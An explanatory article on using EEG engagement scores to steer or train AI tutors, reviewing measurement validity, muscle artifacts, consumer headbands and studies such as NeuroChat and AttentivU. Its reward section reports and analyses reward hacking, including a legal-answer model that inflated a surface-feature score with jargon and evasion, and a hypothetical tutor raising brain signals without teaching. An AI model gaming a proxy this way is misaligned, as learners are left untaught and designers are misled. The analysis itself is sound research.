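# Brain Signals as Objectives for AI Tutors: EEG Engagement Measures, Gaming, and the Learner's Consent

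## Engagement, learning and reward: the ideas needed

A neuroadaptive tutor is a tutoring system that changes what it does in response to the learner's brain signals. These tutors usually estimate how engaged the learner is from EEG (electroencephalography), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers have also begun to use brain signals as rewards for training AI models. A tutor trained with such rewards could become good at raising a number meant to represent learning while the student learns nothing.

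In *NeuroChat*, Baradari, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) built a tutor of this kind around a chatbot. A student puts on a headband with a few dry electrodes and asks about the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in nineteenth-century China. While she reads the answer, a web page computes an engagement score every second from the last fifteen seconds of signal. When she starts typing her next question, the page freezes the score, which it then sends to the language model with her question without showing it to her. The sample reply for a score of 0.1 tells a story in which the rebellion tears through China "like a storm", and ends with a question about which parts intrigue her. For a score of 0.9, the
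reply is a compact account of reforms, crop failure and the collapse of trade.

### Reading a brain signal

Firing neurons produce small voltages, and the electrodes pick up a mixture of rhythms from many of them. Software separates the mixture into frequency bands, measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second: theta at about 4–7 Hz, alpha at about 7–12 Hz and beta at about 12–30 Hz. The limits vary from study to study. Researchers commonly link alpha to relaxation and beta to concentrated work. The score in the scene above is an engagement index, which is beta power divided by the sum of alpha and theta power.

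The electrodes also pick up artifacts, which are any parts of the recording that do not come from the brain. Blinking, tensing the face and turning the head all leave traces, which is one reason the NeuroChat page stops updating the score while the student types. *Using neurophysiological signals that reflect cognitive or affective state* (Brouwer, Zander and colleagues, 2015) notes that movement shifts the sensors and wires, that rotating the eyes creates a voltage of its own, and that planning and making a movement changes brain activity. No artifact filter will remove that last effect, because it is real brain activity, even though it has nothing to do with engagement.

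The student in the scene reads while the system monitors her brain signals, and she sends it no mental commands. Engineers call this a passive brain-computer interface. *Theoretical Perspective on an Ideomotor Brain-Computer Interface* contrasts it with active interfaces, in which the user deliberately applies a mental strategy to make something happen. *An open-source human-in-the-loop BCI research framework* gives the examples of thinking "left" or "stop", or imagining moving a limb. In a reactive interface, which sits between the two, the user chooses which of several outside stimuli to attend to. "Passive" describes how designers intend people to use the system, and a learner who knows about the score can still try to change it.

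### Five things that are easy to confuse

Attention means directing the mind to one thing rather than another. Engagement adds effort and motivation. Baradari and colleagues define it as the sustained allocation of cognitive and attentional resources to a task. Dehais, Lafont and colleagues (2020), in *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance*, call it an effortful investment in a goal and distinguish it from arousal, the body's readiness to respond. Mental workload is the demand a task makes on a particular person's capacity, so the same page of algebra is a much heavier load for a beginner than for a teacher. Enjoyment is liking the experience. Learning is a change in what the person knows or can do afterwards, usually measured by learning gain, the improvement in a test score from before a lesson to after it.

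Designers do confuse these ideas. The NeuroChat team first prompted the language model to optimize for engagement, and its replies were casual and upbeat, as if engagement meant enjoyment. The teaching became more suitable when the team presented the score as a proxy for cognitive load. The final prompt still described the same score as engagement, as arousal and as cognitive load.

A student working on a problem that is too hard can be highly engaged yet learn little. Baradari and colleagues cite an EEG study of medical students on a reasoning task in which engagement correlated with performance overall, but struggling students showed the highest engagement. Dehais and colleagues describe a related state in adults at work, perseveration, in which people persist with a plan that has stopped making sense. In their example, an aircrew set on landing in bad weather can usually perform every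 action required, and puts in more effort as the goal becomes less attainable. A student who applies the wrong formula with growing determination is in much the same position.

A student can pay close attention with little effort, as when she follows every word of a fluent lecture but does no work of her own. Students can also enjoy such lectures more while learning less from them. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Louis Deslauriers, Logan McCarty and colleagues randomly assigned Harvard physics students to a polished lecture or to solving problems in small groups, with the same content and handouts. The groups swapped for the next topic. Students learned more when they solved problems but felt that they had learned less. The Hechinger Report recounts that the lecture students agreed more strongly that they had enjoyed the class and wished all their physics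 courses were taught that way. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a later randomized trial, students felt they learned more in the active sessions, possibly because they were further along in their studies and better judges of their own progress. Enjoyment is therefore an unreliable signal for a tutor to follow, because it tracks learning for some students and misleads others.

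Workload has an even less settled relation to learning. John Sweller's *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988) argues that a novice who solves a problem by repeatedly comparing her current position with the goal uses up the capacity she needs to form a schema, the organized knowledge that lets an expert recognize a type of problem. She may solve the problem but learn little from it. Worked examples, which lay out each step of a solution, lower the load, and novices generally learn more from them. In *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism* (2026), Bichler, Stadler and colleagues analysed 115 university students working on statistics problems with or without such examples. The examples improved the students' own explanations, which in turn improved their learning, mainly among those with less prior knowledge or less working memory. The advantage of worked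 examples shrinks and can reverse for learners who already know the field.

*The influence of the order and congruency* describes productive failure, an idea that the learning scientist Manu Kapur developed. Students first attempt problems they probably cannot solve, and a teacher explains the method afterwards. The struggle is supposed to prepare them for the explanation. We therefore cannot tell from a high workload reading alone whether a student is wasting her time or is close to understanding.

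EEG can change without any change in test results. In *Preference vs. Performance*, Adusumilli, Giri and colleagues (2026) taught 37 graduate students in half-hour sessions and tested whether it helped to match the format (visual, spoken, written or hands-on) to each student's stated preference. Matching did not reliably help. About 38% of the students improved on the test and 41% got worse. An EEG classifier nevertheless distinguished matched from mismatched parts of the lesson with 83% accuracy on research-grade equipment, though only 56% on a consumer headset. Only eight students wore EEG equipment. And since the formats differ in what students see, hear and do, the classifier may have detected the format rather than engagement, the kind of confound that Brouwer and colleagues warn about. Adusumilli and colleagues still recommend using preferences for "engagement optimization", guided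 by live brain signals.

Similarly, learners had higher EEG engagement scores with NeuroChat than with an ordinary chatbot, but their quiz scores were practically equal, at 61.02% and 60.66%. A quiz straight after a lesson is a narrow test, and a longer study might find a difference that it missed. Few such studies exist for any kind of AI tutor. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) found less evidence on human learning gains from tutors built on language models, especially for knowledge that lasts or carries over to new problems.

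### Reward, proxies and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts so that actions with higher rewards become more likely, whatever the reward measures.

NeuroChat's language model received the score as information, not as a reward, along with hints in the prompt that storytelling or a more energetic tone could raise it. If the score were used as a reward, training would strengthen whatever kind of reply came before a high score. Each trial reply would also need a student in a headband. Developers avoid this sort of difficulty with a reward model, which is trained to predict the reward. *StudentSim* (2026) offers an example from chess teaching, without brain signals. Its developers trained a simulated student and used its responses as the reward for a tutor, which then did better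 with human learners than a version without reinforcement learning. This method adds the risk that the simulation is wrong about the student to the existing risk that her reaction is a poor guide to what she has learned.

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one wants. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) writes the true objective as *r\**(*x*, *y*) and the proxy as *r̃*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is the situation and *y* is the reply. Nobody can observe the true objective directly during training. For an AI tutor, *x* is a student's question, the true objective could be how much she learns, and the proxy could be her EEG score while she reads the reply. The proxy is misspecified if it ranks replies differently from the true objective. If reply A teaches more than reply B but B gets the higher EEG score, training favours B.

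Early in training, according to the survey, high scores on a misspecified proxy go along with real quality. Further training pushes the program towards unusual outputs, for which high scores no longer go along with quality. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The program is then reward hacking, which means it raises the reward in a way its designers did not intend, without achieving what the reward was meant to represent. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats a well-known example, in which an agent in a racing game spins in circles to collect points and never finishes the race.

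The survey defines reward hacking more narrowly, requiring the true objective to get worse. A tutor that raised brain signals but left learning unchanged would be reward hacking in the broad sense used here, but not in the survey's.

Language models also provide examples. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a model trained to answer legal questions using a score that measured surface features of legal writing and did not penalize declining to commit to an answer. After training, the model wrote longer answers with more jargon and citations, and avoided taking a position. Its score rose, but its answers were no more correct. The model need not have intended to game the score. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) concludes from earlier research that the gap between proxy and quality is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends, and that it widens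 as optimization gets stronger.

Evidence from real tutoring is weaker. *MC-CPO* (2026) searched the logs of two online learning platforms for correct answers that came with no rise in the platform's estimate of the student's mastery. It found them in 26.5% of interactions on one platform and 3.1% on the other, and calls the pattern reward hacking. That label seems too strong, because the engagement signal here is a correct answer, not EEG, and a student who had already mastered the topic would produce the same record. The logs show that correct answers can occur without a rise in estimated mastery, but not that a tutor caused this.

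### Two kinds of gaming, and who is adapting

People can also learn to change their own signals. Biofeedback shows a person a measure of a bodily process, such as heart rate, so that they can learn to regulate it. Neurofeedback is a type of biofeedback in which a person sees or hears a measure of their own brain activity and is rewarded for changing it. Baradari and colleagues describe a similar system, AttentivU, which uses a headband that vibrates when the wearer's engagement drops and leaves the wearer to adjust, without changing the lesson.

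They also describe Joie, a running game that the player controls through an EEG marker associated with positive emotion, for example by imagining joyful scenes. Playing Joie is gaming in the innocent sense. Gaming can also mean raising a measure without increasing the thing it stands for. Someone who kept the Joie character running by tensing their face, if the system registered the tension as joy, would be gaming in both senses. From here on, "gaming" refers only to gaming a measure.

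The learner, the tutor and the designer can each change an engagement score. The learner can do it by concentrating, or by tensing her facial muscles, which can distort the reading. NeuroChat's participants had little opportunity to change their scores on purpose because nobody had told them that the chatbot adapted to them, although one guessed that it could detect when a person was not engaged. The tutor changes the score by adjusting its replies.

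The designer can change a student's engagement score without any change in the student's behaviour. NeuroChat calibrates each student's scale with two minutes of rest and two minutes of a word game, then scores later readings by where they fall between the lowest and highest calibration values. If the calibration runs from 0.4 to 1.2, a reading of 0.8 gives a score of 0.5. If an easier word game had produced a maximum of 1.0, the same reading would give 0.67.

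In neurofeedback, the learner adapts and the program can stay the same. In NeuroChat, the program changes its replies during the conversation, and the learner never sees the engagement score. A tutor trained with the score as a reward would change more deeply and would carry habits learned with some students over to others. Designers also adapt between versions. A company that tests two tutors and releases the one with the higher average score is optimizing the proxy, even if the product uses no reinforcement learning.

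## What EEG measures of engagement show

The engagement index comes from aviation research. As automation took over more of the work of flying, researchers worried that pilots who mostly watched a screen would react slowly when something went wrong. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, built a system that used an operator's EEG to decide whether the operator or the computer should do a task. The system needed a single number for this decision. Of the candidates they tried, the best was

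*E* = β / (α + θ),

where β, α and θ are the power in the beta, alpha and theta bands. Beta goes with concentrated work, and alpha and theta with rest or tiredness, so the ratio should go up as a person becomes more involved.

Pope and colleagues tested candidate indices in a feedback loop and chose *E* because it best showed the expected contrast between negative and positive feedback. Under negative feedback, the system gave the operator the task when the index fell and took it away when the index rose. If the index tracks involvement, doing the task should raise it and watching should lower it, which would keep it near a steady level. Under positive feedback, the system gave the operator the task when the index rose and took it away when the index fell, which should drive the index to an extreme.

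Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, reports that that experiment had only six subjects and repeats it with 36 students doing a joystick tracking task. *E* again produced more switches between manual and automatic control under negative feedback, while two simpler ratios, β/α and 1/α, gave no consistent pattern. The students also tracked slightly better under negative feedback, with an average error of 11.07 against 12.03. But Freeman had tracking data for only 18 of them, and the improvement did not depend on which ratio controlled the system.

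These experiments are evidence that the index distinguishes doing a task from watching a computer do it. Neither experiment measured learning. Manual control also required moving a joystick, so hand movement changed along with involvement. Freeman left open whether the system would work differently with more cognitive tasks, and reading a history lesson is such a task.

### From voltage to score

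NeuroChat uses the same formula. Its headband samples the voltage at each electrode 256 times a second, and the software turns the samples into a score in five steps:

1. It filters the signal, keeping frequencies from 1 to 30 Hz and removing the 60 Hz hum of American power lines.
2. It cuts the signal into overlapping one-second pieces.
3. It uses a Fourier transform, which works out how much of each frequency a signal contains, to find the power in theta (4–7 Hz), alpha (7–11 Hz) and beta (11–20 Hz).
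4. It calculates *E* and averages it over the last 15 seconds, to smooth out momentary jumps.
5. It places the average on the student's own scale: score = (*E* − *E*min) / (*E*max − *E*min).

*E*min and *E*max are the lowest and highest values from the calibration, when the student first relaxes and then plays a word game.

Suppose a student reads quietly with a beta power of 6, an alpha power of 8 and a theta power of 7, in arbitrary units. Then *E* = 6 / (8 + 7) = 0.40. If her calibration limits are 0.25 and 0.65, her score is (0.40 − 0.25) / (0.65 − 0.25) = 0.375. She then tenses her jaw, and the muscles add 3 to the beta reading. Although nothing has changed in her brain, *E* becomes 9 / 15 = 0.60 and her score rises to 0.875.

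| Invented case | Beta | Alpha | Theta | *E* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet reading | 6 | 8 | 7 | 0.40 | 0.375 |
| Jaw tension | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.875 |
| Real drop in alpha | 6 | 3 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.875 |
| Frequent blinking | 6 | 8 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

A real drop in alpha, from 8 to 3, gives the same score as the tense jaw, so a tutor that receives only the score cannot tell them apart. Blinks and other eye movements lower the score, because they mainly add power at low frequencies, including theta.

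Artifacts during calibration also affect later scores. If the student had clenched her jaw during the word game, raising her upper limit to 0.85, her quiet reading would score only 0.25.

### Muscle activity in the beta band

Muscles produce electrical signals when they contract, and scalp electrodes pick these up along with the brain's. In *EMG contamination of EEG*, Goncharova, McFarland and colleagues (2003) measured how far the muscle signals spread. They recorded from 64 places on the scalp while 25 healthy adults raised their eyebrows or clenched their jaws at a set fraction of full strength, using an on-screen cursor to help keep the force steady.

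The forehead muscles produced their strongest signal at 20–30 Hz. The jaw muscles at the temples were strongest at 40–80 Hz but had a smaller peak around 20 Hz. Individual recordings often showed sharp peaks in the beta range, resembling a real beta rhythm. At only 15% of full strength, the muscle signal was detectable even near the top of the head at frequencies above 12 Hz. In 12 of the 25 people, rhythmic muscle spikes appeared at one of the electrodes during rest.

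NeuroChat's filter keeps everything from 1 to 30 Hz, so it cannot remove this muscle activity. But its beta band stops at 20 Hz, which leaves out most of the forehead peak, so the band probably picks up less muscle activity than one reaching 30 Hz would. The worked example is also simpler than a real recording, because jaw clenching raised alpha near the temples as well as beta. If the tense jaw added 1 to alpha and 3 to beta, the score would be 0.78 instead of 0.875.

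Muscle contamination is worst close to the contracting muscle, and headbands sit close to muscles. The review *Smart Wearable EEG Devices* describes a typical headband with one to four channels around the forehead and temples. NeuroChat's headband has two electrodes on the forehead and two behind the ears. Freeman recorded from the top and back of the head, where Pope and colleagues had got their best results. A headband therefore applies Pope and colleagues' formula to signals from a different part of the head, where muscles interfere more. Goncharova and colleagues also warn that muscle activity can't be recognized by recording from only one or a few places, which is a problem for any device with four electrodes.

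People may tense their muscles more when they think hard, so muscle activity could bias the score as well as make it noisier. *Thinking activates EMG in scalp electrical recordings* (2008) describes recordings from 98 people doing mental tasks, and from four others whose muscles the researchers had temporarily paralysed with drugs. High-frequency power generally rose during mental tasks, and the researchers propose that much of the rise came from muscles. The study focused mainly on the gamma range, above 30 Hz, so the result applies only partly to beta.

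To the extent that facial muscle tension affects an engagement index, the index could distinguish easy from hard work partly because students tighten their faces when they concentrate. It would then be wrong when someone tensed for another reason, such as a cold room, or on purpose, as some people in neurofeedback studies have done.

### Consumer headbands and laboratory equipment

Mikhaylov, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of EEG Signal Spectral Characteristics Obtained with Consumer- and Research-Grade Devices*, recorded 19 volunteers at rest with three consumer devices and a laboratory system. One of the consumer devices was a Muse S, from the same maker as NeuroChat's Muse 2. In 17 recordings, the signal from its electrodes near the ears did not look like EEG, although the indicators in the Muse software were green. Its forehead electrodes did better, but their readings correlated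 significantly with the laboratory system's only in the high beta and gamma bands, at 0.46 and 0.47. They did not correlate significantly in theta, alpha or low beta, the bands that NeuroChat's index uses.

Another headband, the PSBD Headband Pro, agreed much better with the laboratory system, with correlations at the back of the head of 0.90 for alpha and 0.69 for low beta. This suggests that dry electrodes can work, at least on people sitting still.

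The poor result for the Muse may not apply to other units. Mikhaylov and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have been faulty. They also recorded with one device after another, so the volunteers' brain activity could have changed in between. Earlier studies disagree about the Muse, and one that found good agreement wetted the electrodes and processed the signal in ways that ordinary users do not. *How is a psychotherapeutic process like a psychedelic drug?*, a study that used a Muse S, cites earlier work that found good agreement with two medical-grade devices, though head movements and blinks made the readings more variable.

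The misleading green light is a practical problem for schools whatever the average quality of these devices, because a teacher with thirty headbands would have no easy way to spot one that was sending noise to the tutor.

### Attention, difficulty and test scores

Even a perfect recording would not establish that the index measures engagement. Nobody can observe engagement directly, so Brouwer and colleagues recommend comparing such measures with a combination of what people do, what they report, and what the experimenter knows about the task.

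Engagement indexes usually change when the activity changes a great deal. *Assessment of the Psycho-Emotional State Induced by Open-Skill Sport Activity* compared 37 of them in people resting and playing table tennis, and most differed between the two conditions. In *A Multimodal Neurophysiological Approach to Evaluate Educational Contents*, the index was higher during an educational video than during an academic video or a text. But table tennis involves far more movement than rest, and a video differs from a page of text in what people see and hear. Either difference could change the EEG without changing engagement.

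Ahmed, Ferguson-Pell and colleagues (2025), in *EEG-Based Engagement Monitoring in Cognitive Games*, changed only the difficulty of an activity. Twenty-seven people flew a stunt plane through rings in a video game at an easy level, a hard level and a level matched to their skill. On a questionnaire, they reported the most engagement at the matched level. *E* was also highest there, but the differences between levels narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.060; the usual threshold is 0.05).

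The recordings may still have contained information about engagement. A classifier that combined *E* with β/α and 1/α, trained separately for each player, distinguished high from low reported engagement with 91% accuracy. That figure covers only 16 of the 27 players, and high ratings outnumbered low ones. For one player the ratio was two to one, so a classifier that always output "high" would have been right two-thirds of the time for that player.

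Averages can also hide large differences between people. In *Cognitive Engagement Profiling of Pilots in High-Speed, High-Threat Scenarios*, D'Alessandro, Mackie and colleagues (2025) tracked the index in eight Army test pilots in a flight simulator and found that responses varied widely from pilot to pilot.

Laboratory results may not carry over to lessons. Chang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Attention in laboratory tasks versus naturalistic learning contexts*, enrolled eighty children aged 6 to 10, who did a visual memory task and then took part in four ten-minute lessons. In the laboratory, researchers usually take a drop in alpha as a sign of visual attention, but the size of a child's drop during the memory task did not predict the child's alpha during the lessons. In the lessons with a teacher, online or in person, children with more alpha looked more attentive on video and fidgeted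 less.

This is a problem for the engagement index, which has alpha in the denominator. If two children had the same beta and theta, the one with more alpha would get the lower score, even though children with more alpha tended to be more attentive. NeuroChat avoids part of the problem by scoring each student against her own range. But it sets that range using rest and a word game, so its scores rely on the assumption that the same rhythms mean the same thing while she reads a lesson.

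High engagement scores are also hard to interpret as evidence of learning. A high score could come from a student who is following the lesson closely or from one who is lost and trying hard, like the struggling medical students that Baradari and colleagues mention. These two students need different help.

Khurana and Liew (2026) compared ways of using AI in *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes*. They gave maths, writing and invention tasks to 48 students at a Texas high school, who did some of the tasks with ChatGPT. As a tutor, the chatbot gave hints but no answers. As a collaborator, it explained an approach and gave the answer, and as a solver it gave only the solution. Students paused most often and showed the most signs of stress, such as fidgeting and sighing, with the tutor. They paused least often with the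 solver. But neither the EEG frequency bands nor an engagement index differed significantly between the modes.

The students' brains may still have worked differently in the three modes. The headband had only two recording electrodes, both on the forehead, and each question lasted two minutes. The index also added gamma power to beta in the numerator, which makes it more vulnerable to muscle activity. Although the behavioural findings are weakened because the two researchers scored the behaviour themselves, their pause counts showed a difference that the headband did not detect.

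### Other EEG measures

A common workload ratio divides theta power at the front of the head by alpha power further back. A rise in theta can raise this ratio while lowering the engagement index. In the invented example, when theta rises from 7 to 10, *E* falls from 0.40 to 0.33 and theta/alpha rises from 0.88 to 1.25. If theta rose because the student was holding more in mind, her extra effort would show up as lower engagement on the index. Using both measures could help a tutor tell a bored student from an overloaded one, but NeuroChat's headband has no electrodes at the midline sites where researchers usually measure this ratio.

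Event-related potentials are brief brain responses to a particular event, such as a word appearing on the screen. Software aligns the recordings from many similar events and averages them, which cancels most unrelated activity, including muscle signals from a steadily tense jaw. One such response, the P300, reflects how much attention a person gives an event and how relevant it is to the task. Another, the error-related negativity, follows a person's own mistakes and indicates that she is monitoring her performance.

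These responses could show whether a student took in a key term or noticed that she had chosen a wrong answer. But measuring them requires many events with exactly known times, and a student reading a paragraph at her own pace provides few, so a quiz would work better. The Muse may also measure these responses better than it measures band power, since Mikhaylov and colleagues cite evidence that it records event-related potentials reliably.

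Another approach compares students with one another. When people pay attention to the same video, their EEG signals rise and fall together to some extent. Researchers measure this by correlating each viewer's signal with every other viewer's and averaging the results. Madsen and Parra (2025), in *Attentional state, not trait, predicts test performance in video-based learning*, analysed 152 people who watched three-to-six-minute science videos and took quizzes straight afterwards. Those whose signals were more similar to the others' scored higher, even after the analysis controlled for grades and working memory.

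Sixty of the participants also watched the videos a second time while silently counting backwards in sevens, and the similarity fell. The distracted viewing always came second, so repetition may explain some of the fall. The quizzes tested only immediate recall, although Madsen and Parra cite earlier work in which the same measure predicted quiz results weeks later.

This measure has the clearest link to test scores of those covered here. It requires many people to see the same material with the same timing, so a tutor could use it for a fixed video but not for a conversation, in which a chatbot writes a different reply for each student.

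### The case for measuring engagement with EEG

Even if most criticisms of these measures are right, EEG can give a reading every second without interrupting the lesson, which questionnaires cannot do. Questionnaires come afterwards and depend on memory, and some people cannot answer them well. Ahmed and colleagues wanted an EEG measure partly for people with dementia, who may not remember how engaged they were.

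EEG may also detect lapses in attention that people do not notice or report. The review *Neurophysiological mechanisms of focused attention meditation* describes a study in which the Muse's own measure of mind wandering correlated with errors in counting breaths. Baradari and colleagues cite classroom research in which EEG showed patterns of attention that differed from both students' reports and teachers' observations. In Madsen and Parra's analysis, EEG during the video predicted quiz scores, but a questionnaire on inattention did not. However, the questionnaire asked about general habits, not about that video.

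There is also some evidence for the engagement index itself. *Modulation of fronto-parietal and autonomic activity underpins preserved working memory* reports that the index changed over the course of each trial in a memory task, and that middle-aged adults who performed well showed higher engagement over the parietal area, towards the back of the head. A tutor may not need a very accurate measure if a false reading only leads it to offer an unnecessary example, which wastes a minute of the student's time.

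When EEG and self-report disagree, however, we can't tell from that alone which is right. Brouwer and colleagues point out that feelings belong to the person who has them, so her own account may be closer to the truth than a brain signal. They also warn that people trust brain data too readily. They describe an experiment in which non-experts found explanations of psychological findings more satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience, and bad explanations gained the most. A parent or teacher who sees an engagement score of 0.375 may take it for a fact about the child.

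Brouwer and colleagues therefore ask researchers to explain what a brain measure adds to easier and cheaper ones. For an AI tutor, those include the student's answers, how long she takes to give them, and her reply to a short question about whether the last explanation made sense. The NeuroChat study compared the EEG tutor with a chatbot that did not adapt to engagement. It did not include a tutor that adapted to these other measures, so it could not test whether the headband added anything to them.

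## Tutors that adjust to brain signals during a lesson

A neuroadaptive tutor runs a loop in which it records the learner's EEG, turns the recording into a score, and uses the score to adjust the lesson. Each new score reflects the last adjustment and guides the next one. Pope and colleagues' system for pilots, which produced the engagement index, used the same kind of loop to decide who should do a task.

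Systems differ in what they adjust. Baradari and colleagues describe Thinking Cap, which switched between easy and difficult versions of a text that its designers had written in advance. They also describe BACh, a piano tutor that measured brain activity with light instead of EEG and chose among four difficulty levels of a piece. NeuroChat has a language model write a new reply each time.

In all of these systems, the brain signal affects what the program does but doesn't change the program itself. NeuroChat adds the engagement score to each prompt it sends to GPT-4-turbo, but nobody trained the model on the scores. The prompt includes an instruction to learn how the student reacted to earlier adaptations, but the model can do this only from the current conversation, and it keeps no memory of one student when it tutors the next.

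NeuroChat's loop is also slow because the model can act only when the student sends a message. If her mind wanders during the first minute of a long answer but she is paying attention again for the last fifteen seconds, the score sent with her next question will not reflect the lapse.

### A range or a maximum as the goal

Suppose a tutor expects three possible replies to produce engagement scores of 0.35, 0.60 and 0.95. If its goal is to keep the score between 0.3 and 0.7, it can give whichever of the first two it expects to teach better. If its goal is to maximize the score, it will always give the third, even if that reply scores high because it confuses the student.

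For a score *s* with a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *U*, the range goal amounts to minimizing

penalty = max(0, *L* − *s*) + max(0, *s* − *U*).

The penalty is zero anywhere inside the range, so the tutor gains nothing by pushing the score further, whereas a tutor that maximizes *s* would always keep trying to raise it. Without the second term, the goal sets only a minimum, so the tutor acts when engagement is low and otherwise leaves the lesson alone.

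Theories of teaching mostly favour a range of difficulty. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development" covers tasks that a learner can manage with help but not yet alone, so a tutor can miss it by making the work too hard or too easy. The limits of the range are hard to identify. Baradari and colleagues tried giving the language model explicit instructions for different ranges of the engagement score, but dropped them because learners varied too much in what they found helpful. They acknowledge that they do not know what a tutor should do differently at scores of 0.3 and 0.7 without knowing more about the learner.

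Their final prompt sets no upper limit on the score and suggests ways to raise it, such as storytelling, but none to lower it. For students with high scores, it recommends more complex and scientific explanations. A student who scores high because she is confused could therefore get a more complex reply, which could push her score higher. Pope and colleagues expected this kind of positive feedback to drive their index to an extreme. But the prompt also tells the model to clarify things when the student seems to need it, so she could break the cycle by saying that she is confused.

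Adusumilli and colleagues propose a tutor that switches between formats, such as pictures and speech, when the engagement index drops. This is closer to setting a minimum level of engagement than to maximizing it, so it would limit how much the tutor tries to raise engagement. But in their study, matching the format to students' preferences did not reliably improve test results.

### A storytelling robot and a vibrating scarf

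Two earlier systems responded only when engagement fell. In *Pay Attention! Designing Adaptive Agents that Monitor and Improve User Engagement* (Szafir and Mutlu, 2012), a humanlike robot told stories to 30 people wearing a $199 EEG headset. The robot began with a three-minute story about the Chinese zodiac, which gave the program a baseline for each listener, and then told a ten-minute Japanese folk tale. The program checked in 15-second windows whether the engagement score was falling faster than its usual trend, and compared the score with the listener's running average. When these checks indicated a drop, the robot raised its voice and gestured with its arms.

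Ten people heard the folk tale this way. For another ten, the robot raised its voice and gestured at random times, as often as it had for the most recent listener in the first group. For the last ten, it didn't raise its voice or gesture, but it still moved its head and looked at them. Afterwards, everyone answered fourteen questions about the tale.

Listeners gave 9.00 correct answers on average when the EEG score triggered the cues, 7.44 when the cues came at random and 6.30 without cues. The 43% improvement over no cues was statistically significant (*p* = .022). But gestures make a robot livelier whatever triggers them, so the comparison with random cues is the better test of whether the brain signal helped. That difference was not significant (*p* = .118). With only ten people in each group, it is unclear how much of the benefit came from good timing.

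Without cues, listeners' EEG scores were significantly lower in the 30 seconds after a detected drop than in the 30 seconds before it. With EEG-triggered cues, the scores did not change significantly (*p* = .121), and Szafir and Mutlu conclude that the cues halted the decline. But the scores may still have declined by an amount too small for the study to detect.

Women reported more rapport with the robot and more motivation when its cues followed their EEG than when the cues were random. Men's ratings did not differ significantly between the versions. Szafir and Mutlu report that recall improved regardless of gender, so the men's ratings alone would not have revealed that benefit.

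The system in *AttentivU* (Kosmyna and Maes, 2019) alerted the learner instead of changing the lesson. It scored engagement from 0 to 100, and a scarf vibrated for one second when the score had stayed at 30 or below for at least 15 seconds. It did nothing to raise middling scores, so its goal was only to keep engagement above a minimum.

In the first of two studies, 36 people watched video lectures on neural networks, Bitcoin and DNA cloning, lasting 11 to 26 minutes. Each person watched one lecture with vibrations triggered by the engagement score, one with random vibrations and one with none, and took a ten-point test after each. The average test scores were 7.35, 5.27 and 4.38, in that order, and the average engagement scores were 51.7, 35.3 and 28.1. The brain-triggered vibrations therefore did clearly better than random ones, whereas the robot's cues had not done clearly better than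 random cues.

However, the comparison was not entirely even. Random vibrations came only every four to six minutes, while triggered ones could repeat within a minute if the score stayed low, so some of the benefit may have come from more frequent reminders. Participants also knew that the scarf was supposed to react to lapses, and some noticed when it did not. One deliberately stopped paying attention during the first lecture and felt the scarf vibrate, then tried again during the last lecture, when it was off, and felt nothing. People who decide that a device is not working may try less hard.

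Participants' ratings of their own engagement suggest the same problem. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 4.52 with triggered vibrations and 1.02 with none. Nearly everyone therefore gave the lowest rating when the scarf didn't vibrate. The lectures alone probably don't explain ratings that low, so participants may partly have been rating the scarf.

The second study tested AttentivU in a lecture hall, where 12 students attended three weekly lectures on virtual reality. Kosmyna and Maes conclude from both studies that the vibrations redirected people's engagement and improved their comprehension. They call the improvement "momentary" because they tested people only straight after the lectures. *Exploring Neural Evidence of Attention in Classroom Environments*, a review of classroom research, includes no other study that aimed to improve students' performance by giving them feedback on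 their attention.

### NeuroChat's results

Baradari and colleagues recruited 30 people, mostly from academic backgrounds and with an average age of 32, and analysed data from 24. They report excluding six for missing or poor EEG and one for not following instructions, which would leave 23, so one of these numbers must be wrong. The headband failed to give usable data for about one person in five, even with a researcher there to fit it.

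Each participant spent 20 minutes learning about *Tyrannosaurus rex* with one chatbot and 20 minutes on the Taiping Rebellion with the other. The researchers varied which topic and which chatbot came first. Everyone wore the headband throughout, but only NeuroChat received the score. After each session, participants took a quiz and wrote a 15-minute essay.

The researchers measured each person's engagement in units of that person's own standard deviation, which describes how much the scores usually vary. Engagement was 0.186 standard deviations higher with NeuroChat, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .063). Many participants said in interviews that they had changed their approach in the second session because they now knew about the quiz. When the researchers adjusted for session order, the difference rose to 0.216 and became significant (*p* = .029). The 95%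 confidence interval ran from 0.022 to 0.410, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to one nearly twice as large as the estimate.

Adjusting for order is reasonable, but the main result depends on it, and the researchers' reason for it came from the interviews. If equal numbers of participants had used each chatbot first and no data were missing, the adjustment would not have changed the estimate. The change from 0.186 to 0.216 suggests that exclusions or missing readings left unequal numbers in the two orders.

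Quiz scores were nearly equal with NeuroChat and the ordinary chatbot, and essay scores were only slightly higher with NeuroChat, averaging 18.27 points against 17.69. The quiz counted only questions whose answers had come up in the participant's own conversation. This was fair to people who explored different parts of a topic, but it meant the quiz measured how well they remembered what they had read, not how much they had covered.

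Several participants thought NeuroChat taught fewer facts than the ordinary chatbot. One compared using NeuroChat to learning for personal interest and using the ordinary chatbot to studying for an exam. Two found it harder to memorize facts from NeuroChat's more scattered replies. Fourteen of the 24 described NeuroChat as more lifelike, creative and engaging, but eight thought the ordinary chatbot's drier style suited the way they learned. One of those eight also felt more stress with NeuroChat because its conversational style pressured them to answer. Such stress might raise an engagement score without helping anyone learn.

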